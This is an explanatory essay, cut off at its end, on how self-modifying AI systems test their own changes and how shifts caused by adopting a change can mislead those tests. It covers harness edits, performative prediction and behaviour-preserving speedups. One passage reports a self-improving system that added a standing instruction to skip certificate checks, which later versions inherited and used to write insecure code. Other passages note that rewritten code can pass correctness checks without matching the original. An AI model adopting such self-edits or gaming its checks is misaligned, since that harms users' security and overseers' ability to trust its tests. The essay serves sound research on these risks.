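# Which kinds of AI self-modification are sensitive to self-induced distribution shift

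## How a self-modifying system tests its changes, and how its own behaviour can spoil the test

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI system improves itself, or the process that builds its successors, and the improved system takes part in the next round. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, credit the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s that an "intelligence explosion" might follow once machines could design better machines.

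*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls self-improvement recursive only when the gains strengthen a system's capacity to produce further gains. A program that adjusts the same parameter a thousand times without getting better at adjusting parameters would not qualify. The paper finds that existing studies show recursive improvement only in limited settings. Coding agents, AI systems that write and repair software with little supervision, are an obvious place to look for it because an agent is itself partly software. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes a change that makes an agent better at inspecting code. Such a change may help the agent fix users' bugs and also make its next edit to itself.

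Any self-modification loop needs a rule for deciding which changes to keep. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) described a program that rewrites any part of its own code as soon as it finds a mathematical proof that the rewrite is useful. The proof must also account for every later self-modification. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) dropped this requirement as impractical and relied on evidence from experiments instead, as many current loops do. The incumbent is the version in use, the candidate is the modified version that may replace it, and the acceptance test is the rule the loop uses to compare the two and keep or reject the candidate.

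### A coding agent that edits its own harness

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the set of prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model that turns it into an agent. It runs the commands the model writes, returns the results and controls when the work stops. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let three models edit their own harnesses in a very simple version of the loop.

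The initial harness has a short prompt and basic tools for handling files and running shell commands. In each round, the agent attempts a set of tasks, and an automatic checker marks each attempt as a pass or fail. The loop then groups the failures by cause and gives the groups to the same model, still running under the current harness. The model proposes several small edits to the harness, each aimed at one recurring failure, and each edit produces a separate candidate harness.

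The acceptance test uses two sets of tasks. The model gets evidence from the held-in set when it writes its proposals, and gets nothing from the held-out set. Write $\Delta_{\text{in}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{out}}$ for the number of tasks the candidate passes on each set, minus the number the incumbent passes. The loop accepts the candidate only if

$$\Delta_{\text{in}} \ge 0, \qquad \Delta_{\text{out}} \ge 0, \qquad \max(\Delta_{\text{in}}, \Delta_{\text{out}}) > 0.$$

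A candidate that gains five held-in tasks and loses one held-out task therefore fails, even though it solves more tasks in total. If several compatible candidates pass, the loop merges their edits to form the next incumbent harness. The model then writes the next round's proposals under that harness, which makes the loop recursive, but only mildly. The model's weights and the checker stay the same.

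The surviving edits are modest. For the model MiniMax M2.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, there were three: an instruction to write a first version of the required output file early, a note on the correct format for structured content such as images, and a message that interrupts the agent after 50 tool calls and tells it to stop repeating a failed approach. The pass rate rose from 42.2% to 53.9%. Across three models and three benchmarks, every final harness did better than the initial one on both sets of tasks. The largest gain was for the model GLM-5, which rose from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld, a benchmark of errands across several applications. The consistency of these gains is slightly less impressive because the acceptance rule rejects any edit that lowers the number of tasks passed in either set, but that rule alone would not produce a gain of 40 points.

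### What a system can change about itself

Ren and colleagues describe an agent as weights (the numbers a model learns in training) plus a harness, which they call the scaffold. A finer division is useful for predicting what a change will do to the world around the system.

The lowest layer is the code that runs the model on particular chips, computing an output from the weights and an input. An engineer or an agent can rewrite this code to run faster without changing any of the model's answers.

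The harness sits above it. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides the harness into four editable parts: context and memory handling, control of the agent's turns and sub-agents, the interface through which the agent acts, and the checks the agent runs before it stops. All three MiniMax edits fall within these parts.

According to Ren and colleagues, changes to the weights are slower and more expensive than changes to the harness and affect behaviour more broadly, whereas harness edits are usually easy to reverse. Some designs fall between the two. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) freezes the base model and lets the loop alter only the harness and a small "steering adapter", which chooses among short strategy instructions to add to the prompt.

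A system can also change the training process that produces the next model, including the data, the code, the objective and the choice of experiments. Such a change affects the next model but not the system now running. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a standard exercise of this kind, in which the company gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks.

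The remaining component is permissions, which determine whether a system may run code, use a network or spend money. Zhang and colleagues count permission policies as part of the harness, and most software puts them there. They deserve separate treatment because a new permission adds to the actions an agent can take, whereas rewording a prompt changes how it uses the actions it already has. A permission limits the system only if the surrounding code enforces it. Shah and Kathrotia point out that a safety rule written as plain text in an instruction file is not enforced unless code blocks the forbidden call.

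### When the test no longer matches the work

A developer wants to know whether the candidate will do better than the incumbent on the tasks it meets after adoption. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as an inequality. Let $J(A)$ be the average reward that agent $A$ earns over the distribution of users' tasks, meaning all the tasks that users bring, each weighted by how often it comes up. Replacing the incumbent $A$ with the candidate $A'$ is justified when $J(A') > J(A)$. Nobody can measure $J$ directly, so an acceptance test estimates both sides from a sample of tasks.

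Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of situations in the test and the mix the system later meets. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a program that learned to predict car crashes from summer data and then encounters snowy roads. The program did not cause that shift, but a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision can change the traffic it operates in. If the warnings work, drivers brake and the predicted crashes do not happen, so the traffic differs from the traffic its developers had data on.

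Self-induced distribution shift is distribution shift caused by a system's own behaviour or by its adoption. Related work calls it performative, and Krueger and colleagues call it auto-induced. Their experiments concern learning algorithms that exploit the shift in unintended ways, but they stress that the shift is neither good nor bad in itself. A collision alarm, for example, is meant to cause a shift by reducing crashes.

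Self-induced shift differs from drift in the outside world in that it would not have happened without the system. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) gives hospital examples of both. An ageing population changes the patients whatever software the hospital runs, whereas a system that sorts patients by urgency can alter the pattern of arrivals. A model that predicts readmission can also change the outcomes of patients with the same characteristics, because a high-risk prediction prompts follow-up care that prevents the readmission. Real settings usually contain both kinds of change. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) models each round's data as a mix of the distribution that the deployed model causes and one that outside forces supply, with a weight between 0 and 1.

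Someone choosing between an incumbent and a candidate can use a few weeks of winter data to see how both versions cope with snow, which comes whichever version is running. But a shift that the candidate causes begins only once the candidate is in use, so earlier data won't include it.

Sampling noise is a more ordinary problem. Zhang and colleagues used 64 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, and their percentages fit a split of 43 held-in and 21 held-out tasks, with two attempts at each. On that split, one extra pass among the 42 held-out attempts would raise the pass rate by 2.4 percentage points. If the attempts were independent and the true rate were near one half, the measured rate would have a standard error of almost 8 points. This error is unrelated to the mix of situations, and it shrinks with more tasks and more attempts.

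A loop that tests many candidate edits on the same tasks will tend to overfit, keeping edits that happen to suit those tasks. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which unrestricted search reached the highest score on its development tasks, but barely improved performance on other kinds of tasks and more than doubled the text the agent processed per task. The held-out set in *Self-Harness* partly protects against overfitting. The model never receives evidence from it, but the acceptance rule uses its results for every candidate, so an edit that suits its tasks by luck is more likely to be accepted. Testing on new tasks from the same source would reveal this.

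Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, show how to tell these causes apart. They rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image-recognition benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and found that accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on one and 11 to 14 on the other. Let $L_S$ be a model's error on the old test set $S$, and $L_D$ its error over the full distribution $D$ behind that set, with primes for the new versions. Then

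$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'}).$$

The term $L_S - L_D$ measures overfitting to the old test set, $L_D - L_{D'}$ measures distribution shift, and $L_{D'} - L_{S'}$ is sampling noise. With 10,000 images, the noise was about one point either way, too small to explain the drop. Overfitting should have lowered the newest models' scores most, because researchers had tuned them longest against the old images, yet the models with the best old scores lost the least. That left distribution shift as the explanation, and Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so anyone who had used the old test only to pick the better of two models would usually have picked correctly, even though every score was too high.

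The classifiers did not make those images harder, but a coding agent can change the bugs it will later face. Suppose a company's coding agent adopts a candidate harness that fixes more bugs. The developers come to trust the agent, give it harder problems and check its work less often. Its code accumulates in the repository, so new bugs are increasingly in code it wrote. The acceptance test compared the incumbent and candidate harnesses on the old bugs. A larger or more recent sample would not have helped, because every bug on file at the time arose while the incumbent was in use.

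In *When Better Gets Worse*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) stress that a fixed outside test can rank the wrong update first, even if the agent neither wrote the test nor cheated it, when adopting the update changes the environment in which it has to perform. In their simulations of poker and other multi-agent games, the test's top-ranked update was not among the best after deployment in 51 of 90 cases. They chose settings where other players adapt to the agent, so this result shows that the failure happens but is little evidence of how common it is among coding agents. *Self-Harness* cannot settle that either, because each of its tasks begins in a fresh environment, so nothing the agent does in one task can affect the next. Zhang and colleagues also limit their conclusions to bounded edits under fixed benchmarks.

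A mismatch between test and use also does not prove that a loop will fail. Cai and colleagues' main guarantee of steady progress assumes that the distribution of users' tasks does not change, and an extension subtracts an allowance for how far it has moved. Sengupta points out that when a system breaks a theorem's assumptions, the theorem no longer guarantees the result, but the result may still hold. Repeated updating can still stabilise if each update moves the distribution only a little.

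This problem has become pressing because AI systems now do much of the work of building AI systems. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, though people still choose the goals. Willison (2026) describes a chart, apparently of OpenAI's spending, in which the daily cost of AI use per researcher rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. If this work relies on tests to decide which changes to keep, adopting a change can alter what the test was meant to measure. That might slow self-improvement in general, or only some kinds of it.

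## The argument that self-induced shift slows self-improvement, premise by premise

The claim that this problem slows self-improvement in general rests on an argument with five premises.

1. A self-improving system keeps a change because tests favour it.
2. The evidence from those tests comes from situations that the incumbent shaped.
3. Adopting the candidate changes the situations.
4. Nobody can bound or measure that effect cheaply before adoption.
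5. Most of the changes that drive self-improvement are of this kind.

If all five premises hold, the system must either go slowly, watching what each change does before making the next, or risk adopting changes that make it worse. The conclusion depends heavily on premise 5, because an effect limited to a few unimportant changes would hardly slow self-improvement.

### Tests, and the situations behind them

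Premise 1 describes nearly every working system. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) finds selection on limited evidence both in a coding agent that edits a program until the visible tests pass and in a search that keeps retrying model settings on one validation set. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), even agents that rewrite their own code may rely on a fixed procedure for judging the rewrites. The main exceptions are changes that an engineer can prove correct, such as some speedups.

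A test can be very accurate overall and still lead a particular loop to wrong decisions. Wang and colleagues, who ran the poker simulations, prove this with an example in which 100 systems are spaced evenly from worst to best. The test scores all of them correctly except two neighbours, whose scores it swaps, so its average error is about 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1. But a loop that only proposes replacing the better neighbour with the worse one will get every decision wrong. The quality of a loop's decisions therefore depends on the test's accuracy on the changes the loop actually proposes.

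Premise 2 is clearest when the test tasks come from the system's own logs. Sengupta lists four things a self-evolving agent produces for itself: the data it learns from, the evaluator that judges it, the components it consists of, and the range of changes it searches. Premise 2 depends only on the first. A public benchmark is a partial exception, since its designers wrote the tasks without regard to the incumbent. But the benchmark may match neither the incumbent's work nor the candidate's, so using one doesn't make the test reliable.

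METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found a real case of premise 3 while trying to measure how much AI tools speed up programmers (METR, 2026). In an experiment that began in August 2025, 57 developers submitted tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. As coding agents spread, 30% to 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Some also said they attempted different kinds of task with agents, relying on the agents' strengths. METR concluded that the data gave an unreliable signal and began redesigning the study.

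The comparison there was between AI and no AI, a much bigger change than swapping one harness for another. A small edit may change the situations so little that premise 3 is only technically true of it. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on AI systems for scientific research, describes changes as having different radii of effect. A script for one task affects one branch of the work, a new rule for when to use a skill can affect many tasks, and a change to permissions or to the evaluator can reshape the whole system.

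### The tested gain and the shift term

Write $J(\pi, D)$ for the average score of system $\pi$ over a distribution of situations $D$, and $D(\pi)$ for the situations that $\pi$ brings about once it is in use. Let $\pi$ be the incumbent and $\pi'$ the candidate. The real change from adoption is $J(\pi', D(\pi')) - J(\pi, D(\pi))$. Adding and subtracting $J(\pi', D(\pi))$, the candidate's score on the incumbent's situations, splits it in two:

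$$\underbrace{J(\pi', D(\pi)) - J(\pi, D(\pi))}_{\text{tested gain}} \;+\; \underbrace{J(\pi', D(\pi')) - J(\pi', D(\pi))}_{\text{shift term}}.$$

The tested gain is what a perfect acceptance test would measure with unlimited data from the incumbent's situations. The shift term is the part that depends on $D(\pi')$, the new situations, so the test does not measure it.

Cai and colleagues derive this decomposition for agent harnesses. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the general version for predictive models, which *Performative Power* (2022) had stated earlier. They distinguish two ways for a deployed model to score well: learning, which means doing well in current conditions, and steering, which means moving the world towards conditions in which the model scores better. For example, a service that predicts a visitor will like a video, and therefore displays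 it prominently, makes the click more likely. So the shift term can be positive, which means a candidate can do better in use than its test suggested, and premises 1 to 3 do not determine the term's sign.

The notation $D(\pi)$ also simplifies by making the distribution depend only on the system now in use. Cai and colleagues assume that the stream of tasks has settled under the agent and that the earlier sequence of updates makes no further difference. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that, in the basic theory, the environment responds to each model as if it were the first one deployed. Real organisations are still affected by earlier deployments. For example, developers who stopped reviewing code carefully under one agent may not start again as soon as the company replaces it.

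How large can the shift term be? Let $p(s)$ and $p'(s)$ be the share of situation $s$ under the incumbent and under the candidate, and let $V'(s)$ be the candidate's average score on it. Then

$$\text{shift term} = \sum_s V'(s)\,[\,p'(s) - p(s)\,].$$

Both sets of shares add up to 1, so the total increase in share equals the total decrease. That common amount is the total variation distance between the two distributions, or roughly the fraction of the work that has changed. The worst possible candidate scores 1 on everything that became rarer and 0 on everything that became more common. For scores between 0 and 1, therefore,

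$$|\text{shift term}| \le \mathrm{TV}\big(D(\pi), D(\pi')\big).$$

If a tenth of the work changes, the shift term can be at most 10 points either way. A tested gain larger than that limit guarantees a real gain. But even a small change in the work could in principle wipe out a tested gain of 2 or 3 points.

Here is an invented example. A coding agent handles routine tasks and long tasks, and at present 90% of its work is routine.

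| | Routine tasks | Long tasks | Old mix (90/10) | New mix (50/50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 70% | 30% | 66% | 50% |
| Candidate | 80% | 10% | 73% | 45% |

The candidate beats the incumbent on the acceptance test, 73% to 66%. The developers adopt it, like how it handles routine tasks, and start giving it long ones, until long tasks make up half its work. It now solves 45% of its tasks, whereas the incumbent would have solved 50% of them.

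The real score falls 21 points, from 66% to 45%. The tested gain contributes +7 and the shift term −28. Because 40% of the work moved from one kind of task to the other, the upper bound on the size of the shift term is 40 points. The actual shift term is smaller because the candidate's scores on the two kinds of task differ by 70 points rather than the maximum of 100, and 40% of 70 is 28.

### When the candidate loses to the version it replaced

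The fall from 66% to 45% does not by itself prove harm. Suppose the candidate had solved 80% of routine tasks and 40% of long ones, beating the incumbent at both. Its average on the new mix would be 60%, which is 6 points below the incumbent's old score but better than the 50% the incumbent would score on the same mix. The average would have fallen only because the developers trusted the agent with harder tasks.

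A different split of the real change separates these effects:

$$\big[J(\pi', D(\pi')) - J(\pi, D(\pi'))\big] + \big[J(\pi, D(\pi')) - J(\pi, D(\pi))\big].$$

The left-hand bracket is the candidate's lead over the incumbent on the new situations, which is −5 points for the original candidate and +10 for the improved one. The right-hand bracket is the change in the incumbent's score because those situations are harder, which is −16 points in both cases.

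A ranking reversal occurs when the candidate beats the incumbent on the old situations but loses to it on the situations that its adoption brings. This is a better criterion than a falling average for whether the loop chose the wrong version, because it compares both versions on the same work. But it misses harm that makes the work harder for both versions. If an agent leaves a codebase so tangled that both versions struggle with it, and the candidate struggles slightly less, no reversal has occurred, but the developers would still have been better off without the change. A falling average therefore still needs an explanation, because people may have assigned harder work or the system may have damaged its own surroundings.

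Wang and colleagues use "reversal" more loosely, to mean any update that looks like an improvement on the test but lowers the real score. In Leduc, a small poker game, the rate of such reversals was 2.5% when opponents had one step to adapt and 51.7% when they had eight. This is good evidence that the problem can grow when the world has more time to respond. It does not measure the rate of ranking reversal in the strict sense, because the incumbent might have done even worse against the same adapted opponents.

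In the coding example the candidate leads by 10 points on routine tasks and trails by 20 on long ones. If $q$ is the share of long tasks, its overall lead is $10 - 30q$ points, which turns negative once long tasks exceed a third of the work. More generally, let $d(s)$ be the candidate's average score minus the incumbent's in situation $s$. The lead then changes by

$$\sum_s d(s)\,[\,p'(s) - p(s)\,].$$

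A reversal therefore requires the work to shift towards situations where the candidate is weaker than the incumbent, and to shift far enough to cancel the candidate's lead in testing.

How common reversals are depends mainly on the direction of the shift, which the five premises leave out. METR's developers moved towards tasks that suited their agents. If the developers in the coding example had noticed the failures and cut long tasks to 5% of the work, the candidate's lead would have grown from 7 points to 8.5. A harmful shift is plausible where people infer too much from visible successes, or where opponents look for weaknesses, as they do in poker.

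Rankings also tend to be more stable than scores, as they were for Recht and colleagues' image classifiers. *Benchmark Transparency* (2024) resampled the data used to evaluate language models and similarly found that the mix of data affected rankings less than absolute performance. Rankings of closely matched models are less stable. University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) describes two new coding benchmarks, one favouring GPT-5.5 and the other Claude, although the models are nearly tied on the standard tests. Part of that disagreement comes from the scoring, since one benchmark measures whether code passes and the other whether a project could merge it. The systems under test caused none of these shifts, so the results show how easily a ranking can flip when the data changes, but not how often adoption changes the data in a way that flips it.

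### Four ways a change can escape

The quantity $d(s)$ also shows which changes cannot suffer a reversal at all.

The argument does not apply to a change if the candidate gives the same output as the incumbent on every input. Then $d(s) = 0$ everywhere, and no mix of situations can make the candidate's output worse than the incumbent's. People may well use a faster or cheaper system for different work, so premise 3 can still hold, but the incumbent would have given the same answers on that work.

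It is also enough for the candidate to do at least as well as the incumbent on every input. Then $d(s)$ is never negative, and neither is any average of it. The candidate that scored 80% and 40% meets this condition if it matched or beat the incumbent on every individual task, not just on the average for each kind. The condition is very hard to check, because "every input" includes inputs that will appear only after the candidate is adopted.

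Premise 3 is false when the situations a system faces do not depend on the system, because then $D(\pi') = D(\pi)$ and the shift term is zero. A program that reads the same sensors whichever version is running comes close to this case, provided that nobody acts on its output in a way that affects the readings. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner treat zero sensitivity of the data to the model as the static special case of their theory.

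Finally, a developer can confine the claim to the benchmark. "The candidate scores higher on these tasks" remains true whatever happens after adoption. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits its guarantee to a declared objective and a fixed evaluation distribution. The narrower claim no longer covers performance in use, which was usually the reason for running the test.

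A change that meets none of these conditions may still be safe if its lead is wide enough. Wang and colleagues prove that a test picks the best option if that option's real lead over the runner-up is more than twice the test's largest error in measuring any candidate's gain. If the largest error is 3 points, a lead of more than 6 points is safe.

Meeting untested situations does not amount to a reversal either. Suppose the coding agent's candidate makes it possible to hand over database migrations, which then make up 20% of the work, while the other 80% keeps its old mix of tasks. The test gave no evidence about migrations, so it no longer supports a conclusion about the whole job. But the candidate still leads by 7 points on the familiar work, which contributes 5.6 points to its overall lead. It would have to be more than 28 points worse than the incumbent at migrations to lose overall.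 That could happen, and someone should check, but missing evidence about a fifth of the work is not evidence that the candidate is worse. If the incumbent could not attempt migrations and would score zero on them, the candidate could not lose on overall pass rate, although failed migrations might do damage that a pass rate does not count.

### Why it is hard to know beforehand

Premise 4 starts from the fact that the tasks users would bring to the candidate don't exist yet. Before deployment, Cai and colleagues can correct for the shift only if they have a bound on its effect, and they note that samples collected after deployment don't provide one by themselves. Their procedure also collects a new sample of tasks after each adoption, which makes the next comparison current, but only for the version now in use.

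Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make the same point about predictive models, and Kehrenberg and colleagues explain how it affects the search for the best one. A deployed model is stable if it is the best choice for the data it leads to, and a developer can check this using data from that deployment alone. Showing that it is the best model overall requires comparing it with every alternative, each judged on the data that alternative would lead to. This usually means exploring the whole relationship between models and the data they lead to, even when that relationship is smooth.

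Premise 4 is most open to challenge on the word "cheaply." Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a developer who understands the response well enough to simulate it can run as many rounds as needed without affecting the real world. A company may be able to do this for a warehouse robot, but it would have more trouble simulating how its own programmers will come to trust a new agent.

A trial with a few users is the more ordinary answer, and it does observe a real response. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies a closely related problem: what a developer can learn about an app's future users when current and future users both react to its predictions. The paper proves bounds on how well such conclusions generalize, so guarantees are still possible under self-induced shift. It also describes a worst case in which the sample's reactions misleadingly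 make the predictions come true, while the wider population's reactions make them false. A small trial of a coding agent could mislead in a similar way if the volunteers were enthusiasts who checked its work closely and most later users didn't.

So premise 4 is too strong as a universal claim. Developers can estimate some responses in advance, and a loose bound may be enough when the tested gain is large and little of the work will change. The premise is strongest when the gain is small and the change could alter how people use the system.

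### What follows from a missing guarantee

Suppose a loop needs one day to write and test an edit, and users' tasks need 14 days to settle after each adoption. A loop that waits for them to settle completes a round every 15 days instead of every day. That would slow self-improvement severely, but only for changes that need the wait. The loop could immediately adopt speedups that leave its output identical. It could also adopt several edits at once, though it would not then know which of them caused a problem.

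A loop that doesn't wait could rely on undoing its mistakes. This works if somebody notices them and the old version still fits the new situations. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, report an experiment by Roesner and Kohno that shows how the first condition can fail. The researchers planted benchmark tasks that used self-signed security certificates, which a program would normally reject. The system then added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after the loop had continued on a clean benchmark. The researchers, not the system, caused the mismatch between the planted tasks and ordinary ones, so this was not self-induced shift, but it shows a harmful change surviving further rounds of improvement.

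One objection to the whole argument is that it treats the loss of a guarantee as a failure, when, as Sengupta points out, the conclusion may still be true without it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which repeated retraining converges despite the shift it causes.

Cai and colleagues subtract an allowance for changing tasks, which can put their guarantee far below the real result. Suppose each of ten adoptions has a guaranteed gain of 2 points on its test, and the allowance for the shift in distribution is 3 points each time. The guaranteed total is then 20 minus 30, which rules out only a fall of more than 10 points. If the shifts had no effect on the agent's scores, the true result would be a gain of at least 20 points. The bound is correct whether or not the shifts lower the scores, because it assumes that each one does the most harm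 it could.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount an earlier version of this dispute in economics. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because an authoritative forecast would change the economy it described. He was right that this feedback undermined the usual reasoning, but in 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true. Let the forecast $\hat{y}$ be a number between 0 and 1, and let $R(\hat{y})$ be the outcome once the forecast is public, also between 0 and 1. If $R$ is continuous, its graph runs unbroken from the left side of the unit square to the right, so it must meet the diagonal $R(\hat{y}) = \hat{y}$, where the forecast equals the outcome.

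The same example shows the objection's limit. A forecaster can know that some accurate forecast exists without knowing which one to publish. Likewise, knowing that many changes would turn out well isn't enough to decide which ones a loop should keep. Someone choosing between two versions needs a positive reason to expect the candidate to do better, and a test that no longer reflects the work gives a weaker reason than it seems to. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, the conclusion itself often failed, not just the guarantee. Sengupta's own design keeps the incumbent whenever the evidence falls short, and Sengupta accepts that it might do so indefinitely.

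Premises 1 to 4 therefore support only the weaker conclusion that a fast loop carries an unmeasured risk, which may be large or small. The size of the risk depends first on premise 3, which is hardest to defend for speedups that leave every answer the same and easiest to defend for changes that act on the world, the training data or the test itself. Higher benchmark scores, new tools and longer tasks with fewer checks are less clear-cut, because each can change the situations the AI faces without changing which version handles them better. Premise 4 depends on whether a test can allow for the shift without too much extra effort. Premise 5 depends on how much progress each kind of change contributes, not on how many changes of each kind there are. A thousand small prompt edits might contribute less than one better way of training the next model.

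## Speedups that leave behaviour unchanged, and speedups that only seem to

Engineers may say that a faster version of a coding agent gives "exactly the same" answers as the old one. Whether it is safe to adopt at once depends on which standard they mean. They use the phrase for several, and some of the most useful speedups in AI development meet only the loosest.

### What counts as the same behaviour

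A change preserves a program's semantics if an observer cannot tell that anything has changed, so the definition depends on what the observer can see. CompCert, a compiler for the C programming language, has a machine-checked proof that its translations preserve a program's observable behaviour. Its documentation defines this behaviour as everything the user or the physical world can see of the program's actions, except running time and memory use. Without that exception, no optimisation would count as preserving semantics. But the exception isn't always appropriate, because if a cryptographic program's running time depends on its secret key, someone with a precise clock may be able to work out the key.

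Ignoring timing, the strictest standard is that the candidate returns exactly what the incumbent would have returned for every input, bit for bit. A program that stores the result of a repeated calculation and looks it up the next time can meet this standard.

Language models usually choose their words at random, so two runs of the same model produce different text. The natural standard for unchanged behaviour is therefore identical output probabilities. Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up text generation, meets this standard exactly, at least mathematically. A small, fast draft model proposes several tokens (words or pieces of words), and the large model checks them all in one pass, which is quicker than generating them one at a time. If the draft model gives token $x$ probability $q(x)$ and the large model gives it probability $p(x)$, the procedure accepts a proposed $x$ with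 probability $\min(1, p(x)/q(x))$. After a rejection, it draws a replacement with probability proportional to $\max(0, p(x)-q(x))$.

Suppose the draft model gives token A 80% and token B 20%, while the large model gives them 60% and 40%. The draft model proposes A 80% of the time and the procedure accepts three quarters of those proposals, which makes 60%. It accepts B whenever the draft model proposes it, which makes 20%. The remaining 20% of cases are rejected As, and the replacement is always B, so B also ends up with its correct 40%. In general, the chance of a rejection equals the total that the replacement probabilities are divided by. The two cancel, and the total probability of $x$ is

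$$\min\big(p(x), q(x)\big) + \max\big(0,\, p(x)-q(x)\big) = p(x).$$

A bad draft model slows the procedure but does not change these probabilities. Since they match for each token given the text before it, they also match for whole answers.

As the previous section showed, if the candidate and the incumbent always produce identical outputs, their ranking cannot reverse, because $d(s)$, the candidate's average score minus the incumbent's in situation $s$, is zero everywhere. The same is true if they produce each output with the same probability. One version may score higher on a particular run by chance, but their averages are equal in every situation.

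The loosest standard is outputs within a tolerance. A typical test accepts the candidate's number $x$ in place of the correct number $y$ if

$$|x-y| \le \text{atol} + \text{rtol}\cdot|y|,$$

where atol is a fixed allowance and rtol is an allowance proportional to the size of $y$. But two versions whose numbers are close can still behave differently. If a model always writes its highest-scoring token and two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny error can swap them, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word.

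A limit on the difference in scores would be more useful. If $|d(s)| \le \varepsilon$ in every situation, the candidate can never trail the incumbent by more than $\varepsilon$ on any mix. A limit on the token probabilities does imply a limit on scores, but a weak one. Suppose the two versions' probabilities for each next token differ by at most $\eta$ in total variation. Over an answer of $T$ tokens the differences add up to at most $T\eta$, so for scores between 0 and 1,

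$$|d(s)| \le T\eta.$$

With $\eta = 0.0001$, the average score on 100-token answers can change by at most 1 point out of 100. For 10,000-token answers, the limit is 100 points, which guarantees nothing.

### Speeding up training code

AI systems are quickly getting better at speeding up AI training code. In a standard exercise, Anthropic has each new Claude model rewrite code that trains a small AI model so that it runs faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Data Science Dojo's summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Mythos 5 gives a speedup of 69.61 times on a similar task.

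Anthropic warns against treating the multiple as a real-world training speedup, because it depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. Comparing models on the same code is more informative.

Anthropic sets the goal and the correctness checks in advance, and a faster training program does not change the task on which the company times it, so the exercise itself involves no self-induced shift. But the rewritten code only has to pass the checks, which it could do without computing the same thing as the original. If the new code computes exactly what the old code did, the argument about self-induced shift does not apply to a 52-fold speedup at all. Otherwise, how far the speedup is exempt depends on how good the checks are.

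### Proving that a fast program computes the same function

Most of the computation in a modern AI model runs on GPUs, chips that do thousands of small calculations at once. A kernel is a program that runs on a GPU and typically does one job, such as multiplying two matrices. AI companies spend enormous sums running kernels, so faster ones are valuable. Language models now write some of these kernels.

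*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey et al., 2026) presents Volta, a program that can prove a fast kernel equivalent to a slow one. Volta runs both kernels on symbols instead of numbers. Where a kernel would add its first two inputs, Volta records $x_1 + x_2$, and by the end it has a formula for every output. It then uses algebra to check that the two kernels' formulas are equal, which covers all possible inputs.

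One of their examples is softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. The plain version and a faster version used in the attention step of language models compute

$$\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{e^{x_i-M}}{\sum_j e^{x_j-M}},$$

where $M$ is the largest input. Multiplying the top and bottom of the right-hand fraction by $e^M$ gives the left-hand one. The real code is harder to compare, because the fast kernel updates its maximum and its sum as it reads the list.

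A GPU also runs many threads at once, and their timing can vary. Driscoll and colleagues prove that if Volta finds no conflict between threads under one order of execution, every other order gives the same formulas. Volta therefore needs to try only one order.

The method covers kernels whose array sizes, number of threads, memory addresses and branches are known in advance, as is common in machine learning. Volta verified sums, matrix multiplications, convolutions and several forms of attention, and each proof took less than three minutes. The verified kernels included three matrix multiplications by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and a convolution that a language model had optimised over 13 rounds. Volta rejected three of the seven kernels in a well-known NVIDIA tutorial because their threads could read and write the same memory in the wrong order. Volta does not support square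 roots, which common normalisation steps need.

The proofs are about real numbers, but a chip rounds its results, so the order of additions matters. In 32-bit arithmetic, $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1, but $10^8 + (-10^8 + 1)$ gives 0, because $-10^8 + 1$ rounds back to $-10^8$. Fast kernels usually add numbers in a different order from slow ones, so their outputs are almost never bit-for-bit identical to those of the kernels they replace. Volta can rule out a wrong formula, but a kernel that passes may still return slightly different numbers.

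### What tests on sampled inputs miss

Most kernels get a weaker check. A developer runs the new kernel and a trusted one on a few random inputs, often all of one size, and accepts the new kernel if the outputs agree within a tolerance.

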